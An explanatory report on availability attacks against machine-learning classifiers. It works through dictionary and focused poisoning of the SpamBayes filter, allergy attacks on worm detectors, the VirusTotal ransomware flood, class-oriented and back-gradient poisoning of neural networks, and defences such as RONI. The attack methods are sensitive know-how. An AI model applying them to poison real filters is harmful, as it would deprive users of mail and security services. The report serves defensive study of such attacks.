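# Availability attacks on neural networks: false positives, outliers and overconfidence

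## What it means to attack a model's availability

An availability attack on a machine-learning model makes the model's outputs useless to its legitimate users, whether or not the model still runs. The term comes from computer security, which separates attacks on a system's availability from attacks on its integrity and on the privacy of the information it holds. A web server under an availability attack usually stops answering, but a model can keep returning prompt, correctly formatted answers that no longer help anyone make decisions. An integrity attack is narrower because it makes a model give particular wrong outputs that serve the attacker. For example, a virus author might get one virus past a scanner that otherwise works as before.

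### How a filter learns and decides

A spam filter has all the parts needed to explain the subject. Its builders collect old emails, label each one as spam or not spam, and run a training algorithm that looks for the function making the fewest mistakes on those examples. In the notation of Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, training picks the function *f* that minimises

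Σ ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + λρ(*f*)

Here *x* is an email and *y* its label, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, ρ measures how complicated *f* is, and λ sets how much this counts. In a neural network, *f* is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and training adjusts their numerical weights until the sum is small. This assumes that next month's emails will resemble last month's. An attacker who controls some of the emails in either set can break that assumption, which Barreno and colleagues regard as the crux of the problem.

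The finished filter produces a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that an email is spam. The operator then chooses a threshold, and mail that scores above it goes to the spam folder. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page for developers, has the example of two emails with scores of 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the folder; a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own chosen answer, so a filter that scores an email at 0.02 has 98% confidence that the email is not spam. (Whether such answers are in fact right 98% of the time is a matter of calibration, and often they are not.)

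The filter can err in two ways. A false positive (Type I error) is a harmless input flagged as harmful, such as an invoice in the spam folder. A false negative (Type II error) is a harmful input passed as harmless. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more spam through. Some filters ease this tradeoff with a third label, such as "unsure" in SpamBayes, the open-source filter on which the Berkeley researchers tested their attacks.

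Attackers can interfere before or after training. Poisoning means adding or changing training data to alter the trained model, and the poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Attackers don't always need to break in to do this. If a mail filter retrains on the mail it receives, anyone who can send mail can supply training data. Some attackers use poisoning to teach the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called a trigger. In an example from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a small square of white pixels makes an image classifier return whatever label the attacker chose (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

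An adversarial example requires no access to the training data. The attacker alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the finished model gets it wrong. The best-known remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer generates such inputs during training and feeds them back with their correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few defences that have held up against strong attacks, but say it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and makes training more expensive. The lower accuracy matters for availability because it makes the model slightly less useful even when nobody is attacking it, which is part of what an attacker wants.

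### Competing definitions

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an availability attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) restates a taxonomy that Barreno and others proposed in 2006. The paper defines an availability attack as one that causes "so many classification errors, both false negatives and false positives," that the system becomes effectively unusable, but its explanation of the category describes only a filter that blocks harmless inputs. The 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues also gives a narrower definition, in which availability attacks deny service "usually via false positives". Some teaching material omits the "usually". *Categories of Attacks*, a chapter in a 2025 open textbook from eCampusOntario, cites the 2010 paper but equates availability attacks with raising false positives alone.

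Equating availability attacks with false positives works well enough for a spam filter or an intrusion detector, because such a system denies service by blocking good traffic. It doesn't work for a model with more than two classes. A classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand kinds of object has no "harmful" class, so an attacker who scrambles its labels makes it useless without causing any false positives in the ordinary sense. Barreno and colleagues deliberately considered only two classes, and warned that extending their analysis of errors to more would not be straightforward.

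In NIST's broader taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. This includes poisoning that wrecks a model's accuracy and inputs designed to make a model waste time or energy, even if it eventually answers correctly. The Berkeley researchers define an integrity attack as one that gets harmful inputs past the filter as false negatives, while Vassilev and colleagues include any attack that forces a system to produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker. The distinction between availability and integrity attacks is not always clear in practice. NIST's examples of availability poisoning include an attack on detectors that guard industrial control systems, in which the attacker imitates faulty sensor signals while the detector retrains so that real attacks later go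 unnoticed. Because those false negatives serve the attacker, this looks more like an integrity attack by either group's definition.

This report covers attacks that make a model's outputs useless, whatever mix of errors they cause. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) surveys the separate literature on slowdown attacks, which leave the answers intact but delay them or make them require more computation.

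Attackers can have different motives for making a model fail for everybody. Barreno and colleagues imagine an unscrupulous merchant who wants a security system to mistake a competitor's customers for intruders. Huang and colleagues point out that if a spam filter hides enough legitimate mail, its owner will probably switch it off, which lets every advertisement through. An attacker can therefore attack availability to achieve the goal of an integrity attack. Vassilev and colleagues report real cases of poisoning with both kinds of result. Around 2016, spammers carried out an integrity attack on Gmail, sending millions of emails to try to teach its filter to pass their later mail. In the same year, Twitter users poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down at once.

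### Why false alarms can ruin a filter that still catches everything

A filter's usefulness depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are harmful. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 messages are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 950 harmful messages and 990 harmless ones. Even before any attack, only about 49% of flagged messages are harmful. If an attacker raised the false-positive rate to 10% and changed nothing else, the filter would flag 9,900 harmless messages, and the harmful share of flagged messages would fall to about 9%.

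| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 950 | 950 |
| Harmful messages missed | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 990 | 9,900 |
| All alarms | 1,940 | 10,850 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 49% | 9% |
| Share of all messages classified correctly | 99% | 90% |

The filter catches every harmful message that it caught before. But more than nine alarms in ten are now false.

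The general formula takes a line or two. Write π for the base rate, *t* for the share of harmful inputs that the filter catches, and *f* for its false-positive rate. Out of *N* inputs, π*N* are harmful and yield *t*π*N* real alarms, while (1 − π)*N* are harmless and yield *f*(1 − π)*N* false ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is then

precision = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

Dividing real alarms by false ones makes the structure plainer:

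real alarms / false alarms = [π / (1 − π)] × [*t* / *f*]

The first factor depends only on how common harmful messages are, and at a base rate of 1% it is 1/99. The filter affects only the second. Since the detection rate *t* cannot exceed 1, a filter that already catches 95% of harmful messages can improve precision very little by catching more. With the false-positive rate *f* still at 10%, perfect detection would raise precision only from 8.8% to 9.2%. Lowering *f* can raise precision much further. For nine alarms in ten to be real, this filter would have to flag only about one harmless message in 900. So when harmful inputs are rare, an attacker who wants to make the alarms unreliable can ignore the detection rate and raise *f*.

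Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes the same argument about software that monitors computer logs for break-ins, where the base rate is much lower. Axelsson imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms would be correct. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that figure only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%. These figures rest on assumptions rather than measurements, but only very different assumptions would change the conclusion.

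Whether a filter with low precision is still useful depends on how much harm its errors do. A model's utility is how much its outputs improve the decisions people make with them, minus the burden of handling its errors. Suppose that stopping one harmful message does ten times as much good as a false alarm does harm. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter in the table gains 9,500 units of utility and loses 990, for a net gain of 8,510. If an attack raises the rate to 10%, the filter still gains 9,500 units but loses 9,900, and its users would do better with no filter at all. If a harmful message could shut down a hospital, the ratio might be a thousand to one, and the filter would be well worth keeping even after the same attack.

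This arithmetic also assumes that people keep reading the alarms, which is doubtful. Axelsson thought that most operators would have lost all faith in a detector by the time half its alarms were false. The evidence for that figure came from studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, since nobody had run the experiment on intrusion detection, so the exact number deserves little weight. Still, it seems right that false alarms erode operators' trust, and an operator who stops reading the alarms will also miss the 950 that are real.

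The operator could raise the threshold to remove some of the false alarms, but the filter would then miss spam with middling scores. If the attack has pushed the scores of harmless mail up among those of spam, no threshold will restore the old performance, and the operator can only choose which kind of error to accept. The damage also might not show up on a dashboard. Vassilev and colleagues observe that availability poisoning is usually easy to detect because it badly degrades standard performance measures. That is true of precision, but overall accuracy in the example falls only from 99% to 90%, which might not alarm anyone, and a filter that let every message through would have 99% accuracy.

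### What an attacker may control

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker might have, and four kinds of control matter most for availability.

Control over training data is often easier to get than it sounds. Publishers of large datasets may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, and an attacker can buy some of the lapsed domains and put new material there. Barreno and colleagues cite a worst-case result by Kearns and Li from 1993 on how much data an attacker needs to control. If the developer will tolerate an error rate of at most ε, an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the examples can in general prevent any learning algorithm from reliably reaching that target. For a target of 5% error, the fraction is about 4.8%. Attackers are rarely this powerful and learners rarely face the worst case, but the bound explains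 why a small poisoning rate doesn't guarantee safety.

An attacker who can add training data may not be able to choose its labels. For example, someone who submits files to a malware database chooses the files, but antivirus software labels them. Researchers call an attack under this restriction clean-label poisoning.

An attacker may also alter the model directly. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, and a dishonest participant can send harmful ones. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker must usually control a large share of the participants to ruin the model's overall accuracy. A supplier of trained models can tamper with them more easily.

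Finally, an attacker may control some of the inputs that a model receives in use. This is the easiest of the four powers to obtain, because anyone who can send an email or post a comment has it.

Experiments differ in what the attacker knows as well as what the attacker controls. White-box experiments, in which the attacker knows everything about the model and its training data, show how much damage an attack could do. Black-box experiments, in which the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, are closer to what an outsider could do now.

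Attackers with these powers can make a model's outputs useless in three main ways. They can poison the training data to increase false alarms or errors of every kind. They can feed the model outliers, which are examples far from most of the data, either during training or once it is in use. Or they can exploit the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, so that users cannot tell good answers from bad ones.

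## Poisoning that raises false positives

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno et al., 2008) showed how a spammer could cause a filter that retrains on incoming mail to hide legitimate messages. Its dictionary attack on SpamBayes is simple enough to work through by hand, and the only thing the attacker needs to know about the victim is what language they read.

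### How ordinary words become evidence of spam

The attacker sends emails containing a large part of the English vocabulary. The victim's organisation retrains SpamBayes about once a week on the mail it has received, with these emails labelled as spam. The label is correct because the emails are unsolicited, so the attacker doesn't need to control the labels. Nelson and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could write any message body but had little control over the headers, which is roughly true of real spammers.

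SpamBayes scores each word by how often it occurs in the two kinds of mail. If *a* is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and *b* is the share of legitimate messages that contain it, then

score = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose the word "meeting" appears in 10 of 1,000 spam messages and 200 of 1,000 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 0.05, which is strong evidence that an email is legitimate. If an attacker adds 300 messages containing "meeting" to the spam, the word appears in 310 of 1,300 spam messages, a share of 0.238, and its score rises to 0.238 / (0.238 + 0.20), or about 0.54.

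A score of 0.54 doesn't count against an email, because SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6. The attack has only removed a sign of legitimacy. It also took 300 messages, or 13% of the enlarged training set. With 20 attack messages, or about 1%, "meeting" would reach only 0.13.

Rare words are much easier to move. Suppose "gasket" appears in two of the legitimate messages and none of the spam. SpamBayes gives less weight to a score that rests on so few messages, and averages in a neutral 0.5 as if one extra message had supplied it:

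adjusted score = (0.5 + *n* × score) / (1 + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of training messages that contain the word. The adjustment hardly affects "meeting", but it gives "gasket" a score of 0.17 instead of 0. After 20 attack messages, "gasket" appears in 20 spam messages and two legitimate ones, and its adjusted score rises to 0.89.

| | No attack | 20 attack messages (1%) | 300 attack messages (13%) |
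|---|---|---|---|
| "meeting" (common) | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| "gasket" (rare) | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Huang and colleagues attribute much of the attack's success to this difference. Most words in a language are rare. Any given rare word is unlikely to appear in future email, but several of them probably will, and an attacker who sends the whole dictionary poisons all of them.

To judge a whole email, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5, and combines them by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent tests. For *n* words with scores *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, it computes

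*A* = −2 Σ ln *f*ᵢ and *B* = −2 Σ ln(1 − *f*ᵢ)

message score = (1 + *F*(*B*) − *F*(*A*)) / 2

where *F* is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom, which turns each sum into a number between 0 and 1. If most of the words suggest spam, *A* is small and *B* is large, and the message score approaches 1. By default, SpamBayes passes emails that score up to 0.15, labels those above 0.9 as spam, and marks the rest "unsure".

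A legitimate email might contain ten informative words, all as rare as "gasket". Before the attack, each word scores 0.17 and the email scores about 0.01, well within the legitimate range. If the attacker's dictionary contains five of the ten words and 1% poisoning raises their scores to 0.89, the email scores about 0.63 and SpamBayes marks it "unsure". If the dictionary contains all ten, the email scores above 0.99 and goes to the spam folder.

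The same formulas explain why the attacker uses a dictionary. Adding a word to the attack doesn't change the score of any other word in it, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of an email. Extra words therefore make the attack emails longer but don't weaken the attack. Nelson and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every possible word, and that a dictionary is the practical approximation.

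### How much mail the victim loses

The researchers tested the attack on emails from a public collection of 92,189, based on the mail of the energy company Enron. In the main experiment they trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added attack messages at poisoning rates between 0.1% and 10%. One version of the attack used the 98,568 words of Aspell, a spelling dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most common words in postings to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. An idealised "optimal" version contained every possible word.

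As the poisoning rate rose, the optimal version quickly made the filter send all legitimate mail to the spam folder. The two realistic versions did less damage, but Nelson and colleagues judged that any of the three could make the filter worthless to most users with 101 messages, a rate of 1%. At that rate, the Usenet version caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The Usenet list did more harm than Aspell because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in real emails.

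The Berkeley group later repeated the attack at 1% on smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, and the losses were heavier.

| Attack | Legitimate mail passed | Legitimate mail marked "unsure" | Legitimate mail marked spam | Spam marked spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| Aspell | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Optimal | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

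The filter catches more spam after the attack, so an operator who tracked only the detection rate would think it had improved. Precision is also a poor guide. Half the mail in these inboxes was spam, so even after the Usenet attack about 80% of the messages marked as spam were spam, compared with 9% in the earlier example, where harmful messages were rare. But losing a quarter of one's real mail is much worse than deleting some advertisements by hand, and most people would switch the filter off. The "unsure" label doesn't help much, because a user who has to read a large "unsure" folder saves little time.

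The 1% figure makes the attack look smaller than it is, as Nelson and colleagues admit, because each attack message is enormous. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the Usenet messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so the attacker had supplied roughly 86% of the text that the filter learned from. Training the filter on only the first few hundred words of each message would presumably weaken this version of the attack. The attacker could respond with shorter messages containing better-chosen words, but would then have to send more of them or know more about the victim.

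An attacker who knows something about a particular email can manage with far fewer words. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack. For example, a dishonest contractor could try to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer by sending the customer spam that names the rival, its products and its staff. The researchers simulated the attack on 20 target emails, using 300 attack messages and an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. The researchers class this as an availability attack because it causes false positives. Under the definitions used here, however, it is closer to an integrity attack, because the filter still works for everyone else's mail and the attacker chose the error.

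### Rejecting training messages that do harm

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which tests each new message before the filter learns from it. The defender trains a small filter on 20 messages from the existing pool and a second one on the same 20 plus the new message. Both filters classify 50 other messages whose labels the defender knows. After repeating this with five random samples, the defender discards the new message if it caused too many extra errors on average. The small training set makes the test sensitive, because one bad message among 21 has far more influence than one among 10,000.

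In the first trial, RONI caught every dictionary message and rejected no ordinary spam. Each attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, out of roughly 25 in the test. The most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4. The trial was small, with 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 repetitions of each of seven attacks, but the gap was wide enough for a simple cutoff to separate the two groups.

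In a later experiment, the Berkeley group tested RONI with no attack under way. The defence wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary training messages. The filter trained on the rest passed 95% of legitimate mail, down from 97% without RONI. Most of the difference was marked "unsure", and only 0.3% of legitimate mail was marked as spam. The filter also caught 87% of spam, up from 80%, apparently because training on some ordinary spam does more harm than good. Against all three dictionary attacks, RONI removed every attack message, and the filter performed exactly as well as it did with RONI and no attack.

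The unoptimised implementation of RONI made training take about a hundred times longer, because it trained several filters for every message. That is tolerable when training consists of counting words, but doing the same for each of a million images with a large neural network would be infeasible without a faster way to estimate each example's effect. RONI may also make the filter slower to learn new kinds of spam, because spam that resembles legitimate mail can look harmful in the test even when the user has labelled it correctly.

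RONI fails against the focused attack because it can only detect damage to the messages in its test, which don't include the target, such as a competitor's future bid. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target email, the defence removed only 25% of the attack messages, and only 21% of the targets reached the inbox. RONI's comparison is also much less reliable if attack messages have already entered the pool from which the defender draws the test messages. An attacker might also keep each message's harm below the 4.4 errors that ordinary spam can cause, and send more messages. Neither experiment tested this.

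### Resetting the thresholds

The dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as legitimate mail. If it raised them all equally, every spam message that used to score above a legitimate one would still do so, and the operator could undo the damage by moving the thresholds up. Nelson and colleagues' other defence automates this. At each retraining, the defender trains a filter on half of the available mail and uses it to score the other half. For any possible threshold *t*, the defender then computes

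*g*(*t*) = spam scoring below *t* / (spam scoring below *t* + legitimate mail scoring above *t*)

The denominator counts all the messages that a single threshold at *t* would put on the wrong side, and *g*(*t*) is the share of them that are spam. At a low threshold nearly all the mistakes are legitimate messages, and at a high one nearly all are spam. The defender sets the lower threshold where *g* is 0.05 and the upper one where it is 0.95, and mail that scores between them becomes "unsure". (A variant used 0.10 and 0.90, which narrows the gap.)

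At every poisoning rate tested, the defence stopped SpamBayes from marking any legitimate mail as spam and left only a moderate amount marked "unsure". But even at a poisoning rate of 1%, the defence made the filter mark almost all spam as "unsure". The attack had mixed the scores of spam and legitimate mail together instead of shifting them equally.

The paper's conclusion calls this defence successful, which seems generous. It protects the user from losing mail, and for some users that matters most. But a filter that can't identify spam with confidence leaves the user to sort it by hand, which the filter was meant to prevent. The defence also holds back half of the training data at each retraining, even when there is no attack. Resetting thresholds could still help against an attack that shifts scores more evenly than the dictionary attack does.

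### Allergy attacks on worm detectors

Researchers had already found the same weakness in software that blocks computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. A worm can spread faster than a human analyst can study it, so in the early 2000s researchers built systems that monitored network traffic and automatically generated blocking rules, called signatures. A signature might be a string of bytes that appears in the worm's traffic, and the network's outer defences would block any traffic that contained it.

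Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how to turn such a system against the network it protects. Huang and colleagues describe how the attack works on a system called Autograph. Autograph first looks for machines that behave as though a worm has infected them, chiefly those that scan the network for other machines to contact. It then writes signatures for patterns in the traffic from those machines. An attacker scans the network from one machine until Autograph marks it as infected, and then sends packets from that machine that imitate legitimate requests for some service. Autograph writes a signature that matches these packets, and the network starts blocking the real requests as well.

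As in the dictionary attack, the attacker supplies harmless-looking material from a source that the system has good reason to distrust. An attack on signatures needs less of this material, because a signature is a rule and a single bad one can block a whole service. SpamBayes weighs each word against its history in legitimate mail, so the attacker has to supply enough material to outweigh that history.

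A defender can compare each new signature with a stored sample of normal traffic and discard any that match. In a follow-up, Chung and Mok argued that this defense fails whenever normal traffic has certain characteristics that are common in practice, and they presented two more advanced attacks that evade it. One limit is that a sample of past traffic can't contain requests that nobody has made yet. RONI has the same limit against a focused attack, because it can only test for harm to data the defender already has.

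Also in 2006, James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song described a "correlated outlier" attack on Polygraph, a detector for worms that change their appearance as they spread. One of Polygraph's learning methods scores features of traffic much as SpamBayes scores words. The attacker adds features of normal traffic to samples of the worm, so the learner associates those features with worms and the filter blocks normal traffic that contains them. This is very similar to the dictionary attack, but Nelson and colleagues point out that Newsome and colleagues did not test it on a real system.

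### The VirusTotal case

There is little evidence that anyone has done this outside a laboratory. The most relevant case is in *ATLAS* (2020), the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It concerns VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for security companies' scanners to examine. The companies also collect the files, so an uploaded file can become training data.

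In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. They traced it to many samples that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers concluded that somebody had run one real piece of ransomware through *metame*, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to produce many variants. Most of the variants wouldn't run, but several security companies began to classify them as part of the ransomware family. MITRE says that the variants poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to recognise the family.

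These labels were false positives in a narrow sense, because files that can't run can't lock a computer. They did little harm, since no user needs a broken copy of ransomware. They would cause serious harm only if the models learned to associate the ransomware family with features that the rewriting tool had introduced, and harmless programs shared those features. MITRE's entry gives no evidence that this happened. It reports no harmless software blocked and no measured change in any scanner's accuracy.

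The uploader's motive also seems to be unknown. MITRE lists the actor as unknown and states no motive. The uploader may have wanted to cause false alarms, to make scanners worse at recognizing the family so that later versions could get through, which would be an integrity attack, or just to test the tool. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, files the case under "ingest poisoning", but its record derives from the ATLAS entry and credits the same McAfee team, so it isn't independent evidence. The case does show that an outsider could flood a shared source of training data with manufactured malware and that several companies would accept it with the expected label.

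### Pushing a neural network towards one answer

SpamBayes is an easy target because it scores every word separately. The parts of a neural network affect one another, so a mislabelled example may change its answers in ways the attacker didn't intend. In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Zhao and Lao (2020) looked for a way to control which wrong answers the network gives. Their main attack makes the poisoned network assign as many inputs as possible to one class, which they call the supplanter. They imagine a military image classifier that mistakes birds and aircraft for missiles and sets off a missile-defence system.

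The attack can be written as one optimisation problem inside another:

choose *D*ₚ to maximise the loss of *f*\* on held-out data,

where *f*\* is the network that results from training on *D* and *D*ₚ together

*D* is the clean data and *D*ₚ is the poison. Solving this exactly is impractical, because the attacker would have to retrain the network to find out the effect of every small change to the poison. Zhao and Lao use a shortcut that needs only the network as it stands before the attack. They start with an ordinary image, such as a frog, and choose a supplanter class, such as deer. They then adjust the pixels to reduce

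λ × (the network's raw score for "deer") − (its raw score for "frog")

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. The adjusted image looks more like a frog to the network and less like a deer. Finally, they label it "deer" and add it to the training data. To fit an example with so little of a deer about it, the network has to stretch its idea of a deer a long way, and other images fall inside the enlarged class.

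The researchers measured success by the share of images from all other classes that the network newly assigned to the supplanter. If the supplanter is the "harmful" class of a filter, this share is the rise in the false-positive rate. They tested the attack on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose from 20% to about 70% within 20 passes of retraining, and the share of images classified as deer rose from about 10% to about 60%. Giving an unaltered image the wrong label had little effect. On ImageNet, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 74.9% to 6.7%, and 85.6% of images from other classes moved to the supplanter.

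Those figures come from an unrealistic test, in which the researchers continued training an already trained network on only one poisoned image, so the attacker controlled all of the new data. In a fairer test on CIFAR-10, they mixed poisoned images with clean ones in a retraining set of 1,000. The error rate and the share of images moved to the supplanter (here "airplane") both still exceeded 50%, about 25 percentage points more than false labels alone achieved. That is a serious effect, but 1,000 images is a small set, and the researchers do not show that a 1% poisoning rate would do comparable damage to a network trained from scratch on a large dataset.

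The attacker here also has much more power than a spammer. Zhao and Lao's standard attacker knows the training method and the clean data, and can attach false labels. They say the attack also works if the attacker knows only the network's design and starting weights, which an attacker could plausibly know when developers build on a public model. False labels are harder to arrange, because a developer who checks labels by hand would notice a frog marked "deer". The dictionary attack works with correct labels, and VirusTotal's uploader could rely on security companies to supply the desired label.

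A developer who tests the retrained network before using it would also notice the loss of accuracy. Zhao and Lao recommend regular checks but warn that they take time and money. They also suggest combining several models so that the answer never depends on one, which multiplies the cost of running the system even when there is no attack. The attack is most dangerous to systems that retrain automatically and go straight back into service, as SpamBayes did in the Berkeley group's scenario.

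An attack on a single class is harder to spot. Zhao and Lao used a variant of their method to try to reduce a network's accuracy on one "victim" class without affecting the others. On CIFAR-10, with poison making up half of the retraining set, accuracy on trucks fell by 51 percentage points, and no other class lost more than about 5. On ImageNet, they added 100 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones and the victim class lost 62 points, but the effects on other classes were harder to control. If the other classes had not changed, overall accuracy across the thousand classes would have dropped by only about 0.06 points. An attacker could use the same method to make a filter flag one kind of harmless input, such as a competitor's software, much as the focused attack blocks a competitor's bid. To detect this, the developer would have to check the error rate for each kind of input separately.

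## Poisoning that lowers a neural network's accuracy on everything

Zhao and Lao wanted to control which wrong answers a network gives. An attacker who only wants the network to fail can accept any wrong answer. Even this simpler aim has proved hard to achieve with a realistic amount of poison.

Some of the confusion about how hard this kind of poisoning is comes from researchers using the same names for two situations. In small-share poisoning, the attacker adds some bad examples to an otherwise clean training set. With unlearnable examples, someone alters every example in a dataset too slightly for a person to notice. This is usually the data's owner, who wants to stop companies from training on it without permission. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists "availability attacks", "generalization attacks" and "delusive attacks" as other names for unlearnable examples. Unlearnable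 examples can cut a network's accuracy from 95% to 20%, but that figure is almost no help in estimating what an attacker could do with 1% of the data.

### Flipping labels

The easiest way to poison a small share of the training data is label flipping, in which the attacker copies some training images and attaches wrong labels. Neural networks resist this well. If the wrong labels are random, they are spread across the other classes, so the right label can remain the most common even when many labels are wrong. For example, if half the images of each of the ten digits carry a random wrong label, each wrong label appears on only about 5.6% of that digit's images, while the right one still appears on 50%. A network that learns the most common label for each kind of image will answer correctly. Flipping is more likely to work on a two-class filter, where each class has only one possible wrong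 label.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) measured the effect of label flipping on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. At a poisoning rate of 2.9%, label flipping lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network (a standard design for images) by 0.01 percentage points on MNIST, and that of ResNet-18, a larger network, by 0.16 points on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the researchers flipped labels by a fixed rule, so that a 3 became a 7, which should do more harm than random flips.

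Even when half the training set had flipped labels, the convolutional network lost only 0.07 points. This is hard to explain if the researchers used the same rule, because 3s would then be labeled 7 about as often as 3. The results at 2.9% are easier to believe and fit earlier findings that networks tolerate a lot of label noise.

### The two-level problem

To do more damage, the attacker has to design the poisoned images as well. Zhao and Lao's attack started from a problem of this form, which in full is:

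choose *D*ₚ to maximise *L*(*V*, *w*\*)

where *w*\* is the *w* that minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *D*ₚ, *w*)

As before, *D* is the clean data and *D*ₚ the poison. *V* is the held-out clean data, *w* is the network's weights, and *L* is the average loss. The developer solves the lower line by training the network. The attacker works on the upper line, but can change the loss on *V* only by changing the weights that training produces. Lu and colleagues treat this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds as well as it can.

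The natural approach is to calculate how a slight change to each pixel of the poison would affect the loss on *V*, and then change the pixels accordingly. By the chain rule,

∂*L*/∂*D*ₚ = (∂*L*/∂*w*\*) × (∂*w*\*/∂*D*ₚ)

The first factor is easy to compute, because ordinary training computes the same kind of quantity. The second is hard to compute. It is how much the final weights would change if, say, one pixel in one poisoned image were slightly brighter.

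For simple models there is an exact formula. Training ends where the gradient of the training loss is zero, and differentiating that condition gives, for a poisoned example *x*,

∂*w*\*/∂*x* = −*H*⁻¹ × ∂²*L*/∂*w*∂*x*

Here *L* is the training loss and *H* is its Hessian, a table of how the gradient for each weight changes with every weight. For a model with *p* weights, *H* has *p*² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to *p*³. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with more than 450,000 weights, a tiny one by current standards. Its Hessian would have about 200 billion entries and take up about 800 gigabytes of memory. The attacker would need to repeat the calculation after every adjustment to the poison.

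Attackers can avoid writing out the Hessian, but they still have to approximate, because the formula holds only if training has reached an exact minimum, and developers of deep networks usually stop well short of one. The loss of a deep network also has many minima, and the random starting weights help determine which one training approaches.

### Working backwards through training

Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced "the weights that minimise the loss" with "the weights after *T* steps of training". Each step is simple arithmetic:

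*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η*g*ₜ

where *g*ₜ is the gradient of the training loss and η is the step size. The attacker can therefore trace the influence of a pixel back through the steps, one at a time. Storing the weights from every step would take too much memory, so the method recovers them by running the training in reverse. The cost grows with *T* instead of with *p*³, and for small models the researchers needed only 60 to 200 steps.

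This back-gradient attack worked well against small models with little training data. With 100 training emails and up to 20 poisoned ones, it raised the error rate of linear spam filters to as much as 30% and the error rate of a network with ten hidden units to 25%. It also nearly doubled the error rate of a logistic-regression classifier (which adds up weighted pixel values) trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, at a poisoning rate below 6%. Flipping labels at random increased error much less.

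When the researchers added ten poisoned images to 1,000 clean images of three digits, the error rate of the 450,000-weight network rose only slightly, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. In the same test, the error rate of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% for random flips.

Lu and colleagues later found that such attacks also get weaker as the training set grows, even at a constant poisoning rate. So experiments on 100 or 1,000 examples make poisoning look more dangerous than it is for a developer with a large dataset. On the full MNIST dataset, the back-gradient attack lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points and took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days.

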